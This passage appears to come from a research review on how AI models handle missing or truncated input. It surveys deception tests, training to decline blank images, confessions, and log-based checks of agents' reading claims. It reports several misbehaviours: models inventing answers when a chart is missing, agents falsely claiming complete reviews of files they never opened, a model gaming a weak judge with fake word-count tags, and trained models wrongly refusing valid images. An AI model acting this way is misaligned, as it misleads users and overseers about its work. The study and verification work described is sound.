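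To test the result, OpenAI took CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers, and removed all the charts. It also gave the models a broken browsing tool and asked questions that required browsing. The share of deceptive answers fell from 87% for o3 to 9% for GPT-5 thinking on the chart questions, and from 61% to 11% on the browsing questions.

These results don't isolate the effect of the training, because GPT-5 thinking also differs from o3 in other ways. The test also closely resembles the training tasks, which may be why the model improved much more here than on the broader AbstentionBench. Like Phantom-0, the test can't measure false alarms, because every chart was missing.

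OpenAI repeated the tests with the next two models, this time separating prompts with strict output requirements from more lenient ones. The table shows the share of responses that failed each test:

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing charts | 87% | 9% | – | – |
| Missing charts, strict format | – | – | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing charts, lenient format | – | – | 34.1% | 54% |
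| Broken browsing tool | 61% | 11% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Coding deception | 47% | 17% | 17.6% | 25.6% |

The rise from 9% to 34% may partly reflect a change in scoring. OpenAI counted deceptive responses for GPT-5, but for the later models it says it measured whether the model attempted an answer, which could include a reply that mentioned the missing chart and then offered a guess. The comparison between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 is more reliable because OpenAI gave both models the same test.

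OpenAI attributes part of that rise to prompts such as "Only output an integer". The model can't report a missing chart with an integer, so it has to break the format or make up a number, and GPT-5.2 usually followed the format.

The figures support this explanation only in part. GPT-5.2 answered 55 percentage points more often than GPT-5.1 under strict formats, but it also answered 20 points more often under lenient ones. GPT-5.1 had faced the same conflict and answered about a third of the questions under either kind of format. The format had more effect on GPT-5.2, which was also more likely to answer without a chart even when the format left room to object.

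A developer can remove the conflict by allowing one more output, such as "an integer, or MISSING if there is no chart". Without that option, the program may crash if the model replies with a sentence, but it will store an invented integer.

GPT-5.2 did no worse than GPT-5.1 when the browsing tool was broken. One likely reason is that a broken tool returns an error message, which the model can read, whereas a missing chart leaves nothing in its place.

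Some of the coding tasks described a different codebase from the one supplied, as if a user had uploaded the wrong folder. GPT-5.2 tended to write the entire missing codebase from scratch. OpenAI calls this arguably benign because the model made a good-faith attempt and didn't falsely claim success. But a short question about the mismatch would have helped such a user more.

### What OpenAI tested next

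OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) measures deception on conversations representative of ordinary use and describes no test with missing images or broken tools. It also reports that in health conversations, GPT-5.4 asked for context much less often than GPT-5.2, and OpenAI lists poorer context-seeking "when information may be missing" among the model's main weaknesses. OpenAI again used representative conversations to measure deception in GPT-5.5.

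OpenAI used a successor to the broken-tool test to evaluate GPT-6 Astra. It gave models tasks that would normally require a search while the search tool was unavailable, and counted how often the final message failed to acknowledge this. In an updated version of the test, at maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra failed 1.6% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 77.8%. The gap was only tenfold in the original version, so its size depends heavily on the test's details. GPT-5.6 Sol also failed nearly 16 times as often as the smaller GPT-6 Sol.

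The tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.2 measure different things, so Sol's rate may not be another reversal after GPT-5.2's 9.1%. A model fails the newer test, used for Sol, if it answers correctly from memory without mentioning the search tool, even though it may not have deceived anyone. OpenAI also ran that test without the standard instructions its products use to discourage deception, so the rates in ChatGPT may be lower.

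OpenAI says it built some of Astra's alignment tests after training ended, but it doesn't say this about the test described here. The low failure rate could therefore reflect practice on similar tasks. The alignment tests also include no questions about missing images, so they don't show whether OpenAI fixed the problem it found in GPT-5.2.

### Why ordinary training leaves a gap

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the earlier explanation for mirages, which is that training on images gives a model little reason to look at them and no practice at reporting that one is missing. Each training example contains a question *q*, an image *v* and a correct answer *a*. Training reduces the loss, the average of −log *p*(*a* | *q*, *v*), by raising the probability of the correct answer given the question and image. Every example includes the image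 that its question is about, so the loss never depends on what the model would write if the image were absent.

The training loss may also be only slightly lower for a model that uses the image than for one that ignores it. Ahmed and colleagues prove that the difference between the lowest losses the two can reach equals the conditional mutual information, which is how much the image reveals about the answer once the question is known. Suppose the image always settles a yes-or-no question. The image adds 1 bit of information if the wording gives no hint of the answer, 0.47 bits if the wording makes one answer 90% likely, and only 0.08 bits if it makes one answer 99% likely. In that last case, a model can ignore the image with very little increase in loss.

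This second argument applies only where the wording of a question reveals its answer. Across the ten subject areas Ahmed and colleagues used, images raised accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points, so ignoring them would greatly reduce accuracy in some areas.

What does a model do in a case that training never covered? Ahmed and colleagues suggest that it imputes the image. Imputation is a term from statistics for filling in missing data with plausible values. In this account, the model answers as though it had averaged over the images that usually accompany such a question:

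*p*(*a* | *q*, no image) = Σ *p*(*a* | *q*, *v*) × *p̂*(*v* | *q*)

Here *p̂*(*v* | *q*) is the probability of image *v* given question *q*, as estimated from the training data. Suppose that, among training images paired with questions about the type of fracture, 60% show a broken wrist, 30% a broken hip and 10% a broken collarbone. If the model were asked about the type of fracture but not given an X-ray, it would answer "wrist" about 60% of the time.

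Imputation would explain why Gemini 3 Pro's diagnoses of absent images were skewed towards disease. But the averaging is an assumption that the paper doesn't prove. A direct test would compare a model's invented answers with the mix of answers in a known training set.

The paper has better evidence for the simpler claim that ordinary training makes the problem worse. When the researchers trained the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B further, using only questions paired with their correct images, its mirage rate on blank and wrong images rose from 45% to 96%.

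### Support completion

The proposed remedy is to add the missing cases to the training data. Ahmed and colleagues call this support completion, because the "support" of a dataset is the range of inputs it covers. Their full method, TIDE, works as follows:

1. Collect 3,000 questions with their correct images, from areas ranging from chest X-rays to scanned documents.
2. Train the projector, the component that converts image data into a form the language model can use, to match each question to its own image among five candidates.
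3. Make three more copies of each question, one with a black image, one with a wrong image from the same area and one with a wrong image from a different area.
4. Train the language model on all 12,000 examples. With the correct image, the target is the usual answer. With any of the others, it is a sentence declining to answer and giving the reason, such as that the image is blank.

The researchers applied the method to ten open models, repeating the training for three, and tested each model on 1,000 new questions. The share of black and wrong images that produced a mirage fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. On MMStar, a separate benchmark, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate fell from 38% to 5%, while its accuracy hardly changed. An AI judge scored the answers, and a comparison with human labels suggests it overcounted mirages.

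Most of the benefit seems to come from the last two steps. Training the projector alone raised the mirage rate of nearly every model, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rose from 45% to 73%. Support completion without the projector training reduced Qwen's mirage rate on MMStar to 7%, almost as low as with the full method.

However, the trained models more often refuse to answer questions about good images. In four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, mirages on black images fell from an average of 74% to 0.4%, but wrongly declined questions rose from 2.6% to 14.8%. Suppose 20 of 1,000 uploads arrive as black images. Before training, the model would invent answers for about 15 of them and wrongly decline about 25 of the 980 good uploads. After training, it would invent almost none but wrongly decline about 145, so users would get about 15 fewer mirages and 120 more wrong refusals.

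The four runs differed only in their random starting point, yet their rates of wrong refusals ranged from 3.5% to 25%. The runs with the fewest mirages had the most wrong refusals. Much of this variation was in how readily the model declined, not in how well it told good images from bad. After training one model, the researchers moved it along the same trade-off by lowering the score of the token that begins a refusal. Its wrong refusals fell from 29% to 10%, while its mirages rose from 6% to 10%.

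Experiments with different mixtures of training examples show where the cost comes from. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with mirage rates in the middle three columns:

| Extra training examples | Black image | Wrong image, same area | Wrong image, different area | Correct image, wrongly declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 37% | 25% | 2% |
| Correct images only | 100% | 94% | 96% | 0% |
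| Correct and black images | 0% | 92% | 92% | 0% |
| All four kinds | 0% | 17% | 1% | 22% |
| Correct images, some with unanswerable questions | 91% | 72% | 69% | 0.4% |

The model learned to decline every black image without refusing any good ones. It began refusing good images often only when it also had to reject wrong images, some of which look very much like the right ones. Training can therefore teach a model to report obvious gaps without causing false alarms, but when gaps are ambiguous, reducing misses means accepting more false alarms.

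The model trained on correct and black images also learned nothing useful about wrong images, because it had learned to recognise a black rectangle rather than to check whether it had the evidence it needed. For the same reason, the main result is limited evidence about failed uploads, which may leave no image in the context window at all. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that TIDE mostly covers the kinds of invalid input in its training data.

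Telling the original Qwen model to answer directly raised its mirage rate from 45% to 90%, while the same instruction raised the trained model's rate only from 14% to 16%. Training can thus make a model decline even when the prompt pushes it to answer, at least in one small model. The instruction may be milder, though, than "Only output an integer", the kind of format requirement that caused trouble for OpenAI.

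A separate image-matching program that blocked questions whose images didn't fit them gave Qwen the same 6% mirage rate as one of the trained versions, with slightly fewer wrong refusals. But the trained version correctly answered 45% of the questions with valid images, compared with 38% with the program. Simply instructing the model to abstain when necessary was worse, with 7% mirages and 38% wrong refusals.

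### Rewards for "I don't know" and for calibration

Researchers have also trained language models to reply "I don't know" to questions beyond their knowledge. The last row of the table is a fair test of whether such training carries over to missing input. The model was trained to decline unanswerable questions, using one of the same refusal sentences, but always with a valid image. It still gave mirages for 91% of black images, a slightly lower rate than after training on correct images alone, but higher than with no extra training. Similarly, Tülu 3's training improved abstention on most kinds of question but not on those with missing context.

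Another approach rewards a model for stating its confidence accurately. Suppose a model states a confidence *c* and loses (1 − *c*)² points if it is right and *c*² points if it is wrong. Its average loss is lowest when *c* equals its actual chance of being right.

This incentive is weaker when truncation is rare. In the earlier example, 2% of documents lose their endings, and the model is right about 89% of the time after a clean ending and 52% after a broken one. A model that ignores endings does best by always stating its average accuracy of 88.6%, which loses 0.101 points per document. A model that adjusts its confidence to the ending loses 0.098, only 3% less. If half of the training documents were truncated, checking the ending would reduce the loss by about 20%. A reward for calibration would therefore need a training set in which truncation is far more common than in normal use. Lee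 and Lee found that reinforcement learning with calibration remedies still left models overconfident on unfamiliar kinds of question.

### Confessions

A model could also report the problem separately from its answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a second output, called a confession, when a system message requests one. In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. During training, another model scores the confession only for honesty. That score never affects the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated doesn't lose any of that reward by admitting it.

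OpenAI tested the confessions on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This seems to be a share of all cases, not just those with misbehaviour. If the model misbehaved in 40% of all cases, for example, it would have concealed or missed about 11% of its misbehaviour.

In one experiment, a weak judge scored both the model's answers and its confessions. The model had to write sentences of exactly 12 or 18 words, and it learned to fool the judge by adding "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. Its confessions still became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly all of these failures. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that admitting a fault is usually the easiest way to earn the confession reward, because the model can point to evidence that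 a judge can easily check.

Barak and colleagues compared the model's confessions before and after a later training run. When the model had misbehaved, training made it much more likely to admit that it had failed an objective, whereas before it had often only expressed uncertainty. When it had behaved well, its confessions changed little, so the training apparently didn't produce many false admissions.

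Confessions could resolve the conflict between following a format and reporting missing input. A model asked a question about a chart that requires an integer answer could output one and then confess that it had received no chart. The harness would pass the integer to the program and the confession to a person. The harness would need to request a confession every time, and the program would have to wait for it.

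But a confession can't help when the model hasn't detected the gap. Almost all of the missed confessions came from ambiguous instructions or from the model not realising it had made a mistake. A model that took the first 172 pages of the dam report for the whole report would honestly report no problem. Barak and colleagues add that a model may confess only to what it is asked about, so the request would need to ask something specific, such as whether the input seemed complete. That question might also prompt the model to check the ending again.

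OpenAI designed confession training for tasks in which nobody knows for certain whether the model complied. Confessions about truncation are easier to check, because the harness records exactly what it cut and the judge could compare each confession with that record.

### Training a model to report an altered state

Training a model to admit that it received text but didn't use it is harder, because there is no such record. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) created a record artificially using concept injection. They gave a model ten ordinary sentences, added a concept vector to its activations while it read one of them, and trained it to name that sentence's number. The words don't reveal the answer, because the researchers can add the vector during any of the ten sentences.

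The researchers had the model choose one sentence out of ten because yes-or-no questions had failed as a test of small models. Injecting a vector into Llama 3.1 8B made it more inclined to answer "yes" to a question about an injected thought, but it also made the model more inclined, by the same amount, to agree that the Moon is made of green cheese. A general bias towards "yes" can't help a model choose among ten sentences.

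Averaged over many injection layers and strengths, the 1-billion-parameter Llama's accuracy rose from 9.6%, about chance, to 60.6%. The 3-billion-parameter version rose from 14.4% to 34.7%, and the 8-billion-parameter version from 16.8% to 28.3%. When the injection layer was fixed during training instead of varied, the smallest model reached only 28.2%, probably because it learned to monitor only that layer. When it was trained with random noise instead of concept vectors, it reached only 14.9%.

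Hahami and colleagues also report that the skill transferred to a task the model hadn't practised, which was to say which of two sentences had received the stronger injection. The smallest model's average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, no better than guessing on a task where chance is 50%. At the best combination of layer and strengths, accuracy rose from 49.9% to 100%, which suggests that the model learned something transferable but could use it only in favourable conditions.

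The same procedure might train models to report input that they received but barely used. Researchers could reduce a model's attention to one of ten passages and train it to name that passage. Even if the model learned to do this, it might be detecting the researchers' interference rather than the loss of influence that ordinarily occurs in a long document. A convincing test would use passages that the model had left unused without any interference. Researchers could identify these by checking whether deleting them changed the answer.

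### A proposed training set for truncated documents

These results suggest how developers could train a model to report truncated text. The design below is a proposal and has no experimental results of its own.

Each training item would contain a complete document, a truncated copy, and the same question about both. The copies would be cut in the three ways described in the test proposed earlier: mid-sentence, at the end of a chapter with the contents list intact, and at the end of a chapter with no trace of the missing text. The set would also need complete documents of the same length as the truncated ones, unfinished drafts, and extracts that the user describes as extracts. Otherwise, the model could learn to treat any short or abrupt text as damaged.

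For a truncated dam report, the target reply would list the defects described in the available pages, then say that an annex in the table of contents is missing from the text. Ahmed and colleagues trained models to decline outright, which makes sense for a missing image but here would leave 172 useful pages unused. For a complete report, the target would be the answer with no warning. A truncated report with no sign of a cut would get the same target, because the model can't tell it from a complete one.

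The reward should penalise false alarms, and the penalty should account for truncated documents being more common in training than in normal use. Suppose half of the training documents are truncated, compared with 2% in normal use, where there are 49 complete documents for every truncated one. If a correct warning earns 1 point and a false alarm in normal use does as much harm as a correct warning does good, the model should lose 49 points for each false alarm in training. At the earlier rates, 10,000 training documents would include 3,000 truncated and 50 complete ones that stop mid-sentence. Warning about all of them would earn 3,000 − 50 × 49 = 550 points, so the model should warn. If a false alarm did three times as much harm as a correct warning did good, the total would be −4,350, and the model should wait for a second clue, by the same logic as the threshold for guessing.

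Such large penalties could make training unstable. Developers could use smaller ones and then, after training, adjust how readily the model warns, as Ahmed and colleagues did with refusals. They would also need several training runs, because wrong refusals varied so much between runs of the same recipe.

The main risk is that the model learns quirks of the software used to truncate the training files. Every truncated file might end at exactly 110,000 tokens or lack a final line break. The model can legitimately rely on a broken sentence, which is also a surface cue, because real truncation produces it too. A model that relied on quirks absent from real truncation would score very well on tests made with the same software but would not detect missing input in use, much as training on black images did not help models detect wrong images.

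To check for this, developers could leave one kind of cut out of training and test the model on it, just as Ahmed and colleagues left out each subject area in turn and found that the mirage rate stayed low, at 9%. They could train a simple classifier on only the length and last few words of each document, and see whether the model detects any cuts that the classifier misses. They could also complete the last sentence of a truncated report but leave in a contents list that names the missing annex. A model that had learned only to look for broken sentences would miss the cut, but one that had learned to compare the contents list with the text would still give a warning.

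The tests should include prompts that demand a single number or a fixed format. Developers should repeat the tests for every new model, since GPT-5.2 did much worse than GPT-5.1 when charts were missing.

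## Checking whether a model's report of its reading is true

After reviewing the dam report, a model might write "I read all 300 pages" or "The annex seems to be missing". The reply alone is poor evidence for either statement. The engineer needs a record of what reached the model to check the first, and the original file to check the second, because the text that arrived may show no sign of a cut.

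### Claims to have read everything

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) compared what agents claimed to have read with logs of what they had opened. They gave 12 models five review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service, with 100 to 519 files each. They counted a file as touched if the output of the agent's tools contained at least one line that appeared only in that file.

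The agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't disclose the gap. Claude Sonnet 5 once opened only one of 240 files of mathematical proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full. Other replies were misleading without being false. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a payments service, but it had never opened 85 of them.

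The researchers designed the tasks to elicit incomplete reviews, so these rates don't apply to ordinary work. They also asked each agent to describe the scope of its review, which gave it a chance to admit a gap. On the other hand, a file counted as touched if the agent had read even one line of it, and in 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent had read less than half of the lines.

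People are bad at judging from a reply whether a model read its input the way it says it did. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, told models from 2024 and 2025 to open files one at a time. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed but took a shortcut in all ten sessions. Nine raters who saw only the replies failed to identify any of the 15 sessions in which a model had followed the procedure. Shin argues from information theory that no reader can tell from text alone whether a model did so.

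A reply can sometimes show that a model read the source, because it can contain details the model could hardly have produced otherwise. Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when every line needed to identify it had reached them, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. A tester who knows where the defects are can therefore learn a lot from the reply.

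Logs are better evidence, as long as the agent can't alter them. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) proposes that the harness sign a record of every tool call, so that software can flag, for example, a reply that reports five results when the record contains three. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a script that compares an agent's account of its steps with logs the agent can read but not modify. This can expose an agent that didn't search where it said it did, but not one that gives false reasons for its steps. The log also has to include what each call returned. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) found that rules that check only whether an agent used its tools miss runs in which the tools returned an empty or wrong document.

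### Testing warnings about missing text

The test proposed earlier gives a model complete and cut versions of the same reports and counts how often it mentions a gap without being asked. The tester could then ask "Did this document reach you complete or incomplete?" about every document and score those replies separately. If the direct question raises the hit rate much more than the false-alarm rate, the model can recognise cuts that it doesn't mention unprompted. If both rise equally, the question has only made the model more likely to report a cut, whether or not there is one.

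The position of the cut matters too. In *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026), removing text from the middle of long inputs usually removed the fact that the question depended on, and every model's score collapsed. Scores held steady or rose when the cuts spared those facts. A test therefore needs both kinds of cut. The model should mention the gap either way. It can answer with confidence if only a glossary is gone, but it should not present its list of defects as final if page 280 is gone.

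If a test cuts only data that the model needs, the model can score well by abstaining whenever anything is missing. In *Do Multimodal Models Decide Consistently on Equivalent Optical Spectra?* (2026), researchers trained models to abstain when a spectrum lacked the data needed for an answer. Several of these models also abstained when only irrelevant data had been cut, and their accuracy on those inputs fell by 54 to 70 percentage points. Adding such harmless cuts to the training examples almost eliminated these mistaken abstentions on one set of tables. Tests should also vary how much they cut, since *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that gaps were harder to detect when there were fewer of them.

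Whoever scores the replies shouldn't know which documents are complete. Kraishan (2026) took this precaution in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, a study of agents whose tools sometimes failed. A model that wasn't told whether there was a fault judged whether each agent had treated a tool's result as a problem. Agents did so in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, 58.8% of trials with a plausible but wrong value, and 26.8% of trials with no planted fault. The last rate was partly due to genuine tool errors. The 58.8% figure alone would overstate how well agents detected wrong values, because it was only 32 points above the rate with no planted fault.

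### How many warnings are right

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 documents are truncated, and a model has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. It correctly warns about 18 of the truncated documents and wrongly warns about 49 of the 980 complete ones, so only 18 of its 67 warnings (27%) are right.

Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% would leave about 5 false warnings, so 18 of 23 warnings would be right, or 78%. Raising the hit rate to 100% instead would barely help, because only 20 of 69 warnings would be right, or 29%. In general, the share of warnings that are right is *th*/(*th* + (1 − *t*)*f*), where *t* is the share of documents that are truncated, *h* is the hit rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate.

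Establishing a low false-alarm rate also requires testing many complete documents. If a model raises no false alarms in 100 complete documents, its true rate could still be about 3%. Being reasonably confident that the rate is below 0.5% would require about 600 complete documents without a false alarm.

An office could tolerate the 49 false warnings if software checked each flagged file against the text that the model received. But the same software could just as easily check all 1,000 documents instead of only the 67 flagged ones, and it would also find the two cuts that the model missed.

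### Checks that don't rely on the model

The simplest check compares token counts. If the dam report contains 192,000 tokens and the harness sent the model 110,000, about 43% of the report is missing, whatever the model writes. Both counts have to use the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

The comparison also has to start from the original file, because a parser may have dropped text before anyone counted it. In *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, Li (2026) put unique marker strings in many parts of Office files and searched for them in the output of ten common extraction programs. Every program's output differed from what a reader would see in the file. Two programs dropped headers, footers, footnotes and text boxes from Word documents. In a sample of 1,000 real Word files, 56% had text in a footer, 24% in a header and 13% in a footnote. Many footers presumably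 hold only a title or page number, but a footnote can contain an exception that changes the answer.

An end marker tests whether the end of a file reached the model. The harness adds a random string after the last page and confirms that it is in the text sent to the model. A user without access to the harness can add the string to the file and ask the model to repeat it. A correct reply shows that the end arrived, but a passage could still be missing from the middle. Adding a marker every ten pages would show roughly where text is missing.

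Markers can't show whether the model used the text around them. Questions about every part of a document test this better. The engineer could ask for one measurement from every ten pages of the dam report, 30 in all. If every answer from page 172 onwards were wrong, truncation would be the likely cause. If the errors were scattered, degraded use would be more likely. The tester should first ask the questions without the document and drop any that the model can guess. Even 30 right answers wouldn't prove that the original list of defects drew on all those pages, because a specific question can lead the model to use text it overlooked when making the list.

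### Matching quotations by program

Another option is to require a verbatim quotation for every claim and have software search the source for that quotation. In *Every Edge Needs a Quote*, Duran, Tobler and Vallières (2026) built a system on this rule to find out which hospitals use which software and which products connect to each other. In October 2026, a model read 3,284 web pages about 61 products and proposed 6,428 relationships, each with a quotation that was supposed to be one unbroken passage.

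In about one quotation in eleven, the model joined two genuine pieces of the page and left out the characters between them. It did this in 6% of quotations when it reported one relationship at a time and in 15% when it reported four to seven. Duran and colleagues attribute the increase to the amount the model had to report at once, but pages with several relationships may also have more complicated layouts. A controlled test would have to vary the number of relationships requested from the same page. String comparison caught the splices, and software replaced each one with the full passage from the page.

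A real quotation can accompany a false claim. The study's answer key, which two other models produced, marked 1,615 of the proposed relationships as wrong. At least 1,429 of these had a quotation that passed the string check, sometimes after repair. One customer's testimonial appeared on several companies' pages, each time under a different company's name, so an exact match couldn't show whose product the customer used.

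Matching quotations also can't reveal what a model left out. Three identical requests about one page produced 1, 39 and 2 relationships, and even the list with one relationship could have quoted the page exactly. The engineer with the dam report could confirm every listed defect by its quotation and still not learn about page 280.

The study also shows that deliberately limiting a model's input can lead it to reject correct relationships. Five model calls voted on each relationship after receiving at most 6,000 characters of the page around the quotation, plus any evidence passed on from an earlier step. They rejected 594 relationships that the earlier step had confirmed after reading the whole page. Of these, 391 were correct, accounting for 28% of the correct relationships the system lost. The missing evidence was often elsewhere on the page, for example in a "Trusted by" heading above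 a row of logos. Duran and colleagues suggest using a longer excerpt or giving the full-page reading more weight. But the other 203 rejections were right, so accepting every relationship the full-page reading confirmed would have let in more errors.

Requiring exact quotations can expose one subtle kind of misreading. Smyth and colleagues gave a model one flawed proof to approve. In the runs that approved it, the model had restated the faulty step in its correct form, apparently describing the argument it expected instead of the one in the file. If the model had to quote each step, the corrected step would not match the file.

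### Whether models heed truncation notices

A notice from the harness is useful only if the model acts on it. In *TurnCost*, Kumar and Pandey (2026) examined 600 runs by coding agents based on two open-weight models. Software truncated a tool's output 518 times, and in 468 cases the notice included advice, such as how to narrow the search. The agent narrowed its next request after 76.9% of the notices with advice, compared with 44.0% of the 50 without it. The agents that received advice may have differed in other ways, and Kumar and Pandey didn't check whether they recovered the missing text. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) reports a similar result from experiments in which a program warned agents about suspicious tool results. The warnings helped because they listed tools for recovering, not because they described the fault.

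Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, tested notices in a controlled experiment. In one task, a user asks an agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation, but two reservations match the name, so the agent should ask which one the user means. The table shows how often agents went ahead without asking, averaged over 16 such tasks. The newest models tested were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

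| What the search returned | 36 earlier models | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| The only match | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two matches, no notice | 79% | 93–100% |
| One of two, with the limit stated only in the tool's description | 84% | 38–81% |
| One of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% |

The earlier models almost completely ignored the note, although most acknowledged, when asked separately, that there might be more matches. The newest models heeded it, but were much less reliable when the limit appeared only in the tool's description. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) describes the same weakness. Its search tools are documented as returning at most five results, but models that received five calendar events assumed there were no others.

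A vague notice can also cause needless caution. When a note said that other reservations may match, the newest models rarely acted, even when there was only one reservation. An exact count avoids this because it distinguishes one match from two. A notice for the dam report should likewise give the number of pages sent, the total, and a way to get the rest.

### What the harness can and can't check

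Each check catches different failures:

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Token count or markers, compared with the original file | Truncation and text lost in parsing | Text that arrived but went unused |
| Log of what each tool returned | Files and pages that an agent never opened | Pages that it opened and ignored |
| End marker alone | A cut at the end | A gap in the middle, and degraded use |
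| Questions from every part | Truncation and some degraded use | Pages that the model uses only when asked about them |
| Quotations matched by program | Invented, spliced or altered evidence | Real quotations that don't support the claim, and omissions |
| Truncation notice | Cuts by the harness, if the model heeds the notice | Earlier losses and degraded use |

There is a strong case for having the harness report truncation, because it has a record of what it cut. In the example, it can report all 20 truncated documents with no false alarms. Asking the model to be more careful is a poor substitute. When Kraishan added an instruction to check every tool result, detection didn't improve. The software is also simple to build. In *Stratum* (2026), a memory system for coding agents, every response includes the page number, the total number of pages and whether there is more. The harness in *Building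 Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) saves outputs over 8,000 characters to a file, and its truncation message includes a hint suited to the agent's tools.

But the harness can't detect degraded use. In the runs that Smyth and colleagues studied, agents failed to report about 17% of the defects for which they had received every relevant line. The logs would show no problem for those defects. The harness also can't detect damage that happened before the upload. If the engineer's copy of the dam report already lacked the annex, every token count would match, and only a reader who noticed the annex in the table of contents could report it missing. A model's own warnings are still useful in such cases, even if many are false.

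A developer who can read a model's activations might use a probe to look for degraded use. Anyone else can delete part of the document and ask the question again. If the list of defects stays the same without page 280, that page probably had no effect on it. Testing the whole dam report in blocks of ten pages would take 30 extra runs. Each block would need several runs, because answers vary even when nothing has changed, as when the same page yielded 1, 39 and 2 relationships.
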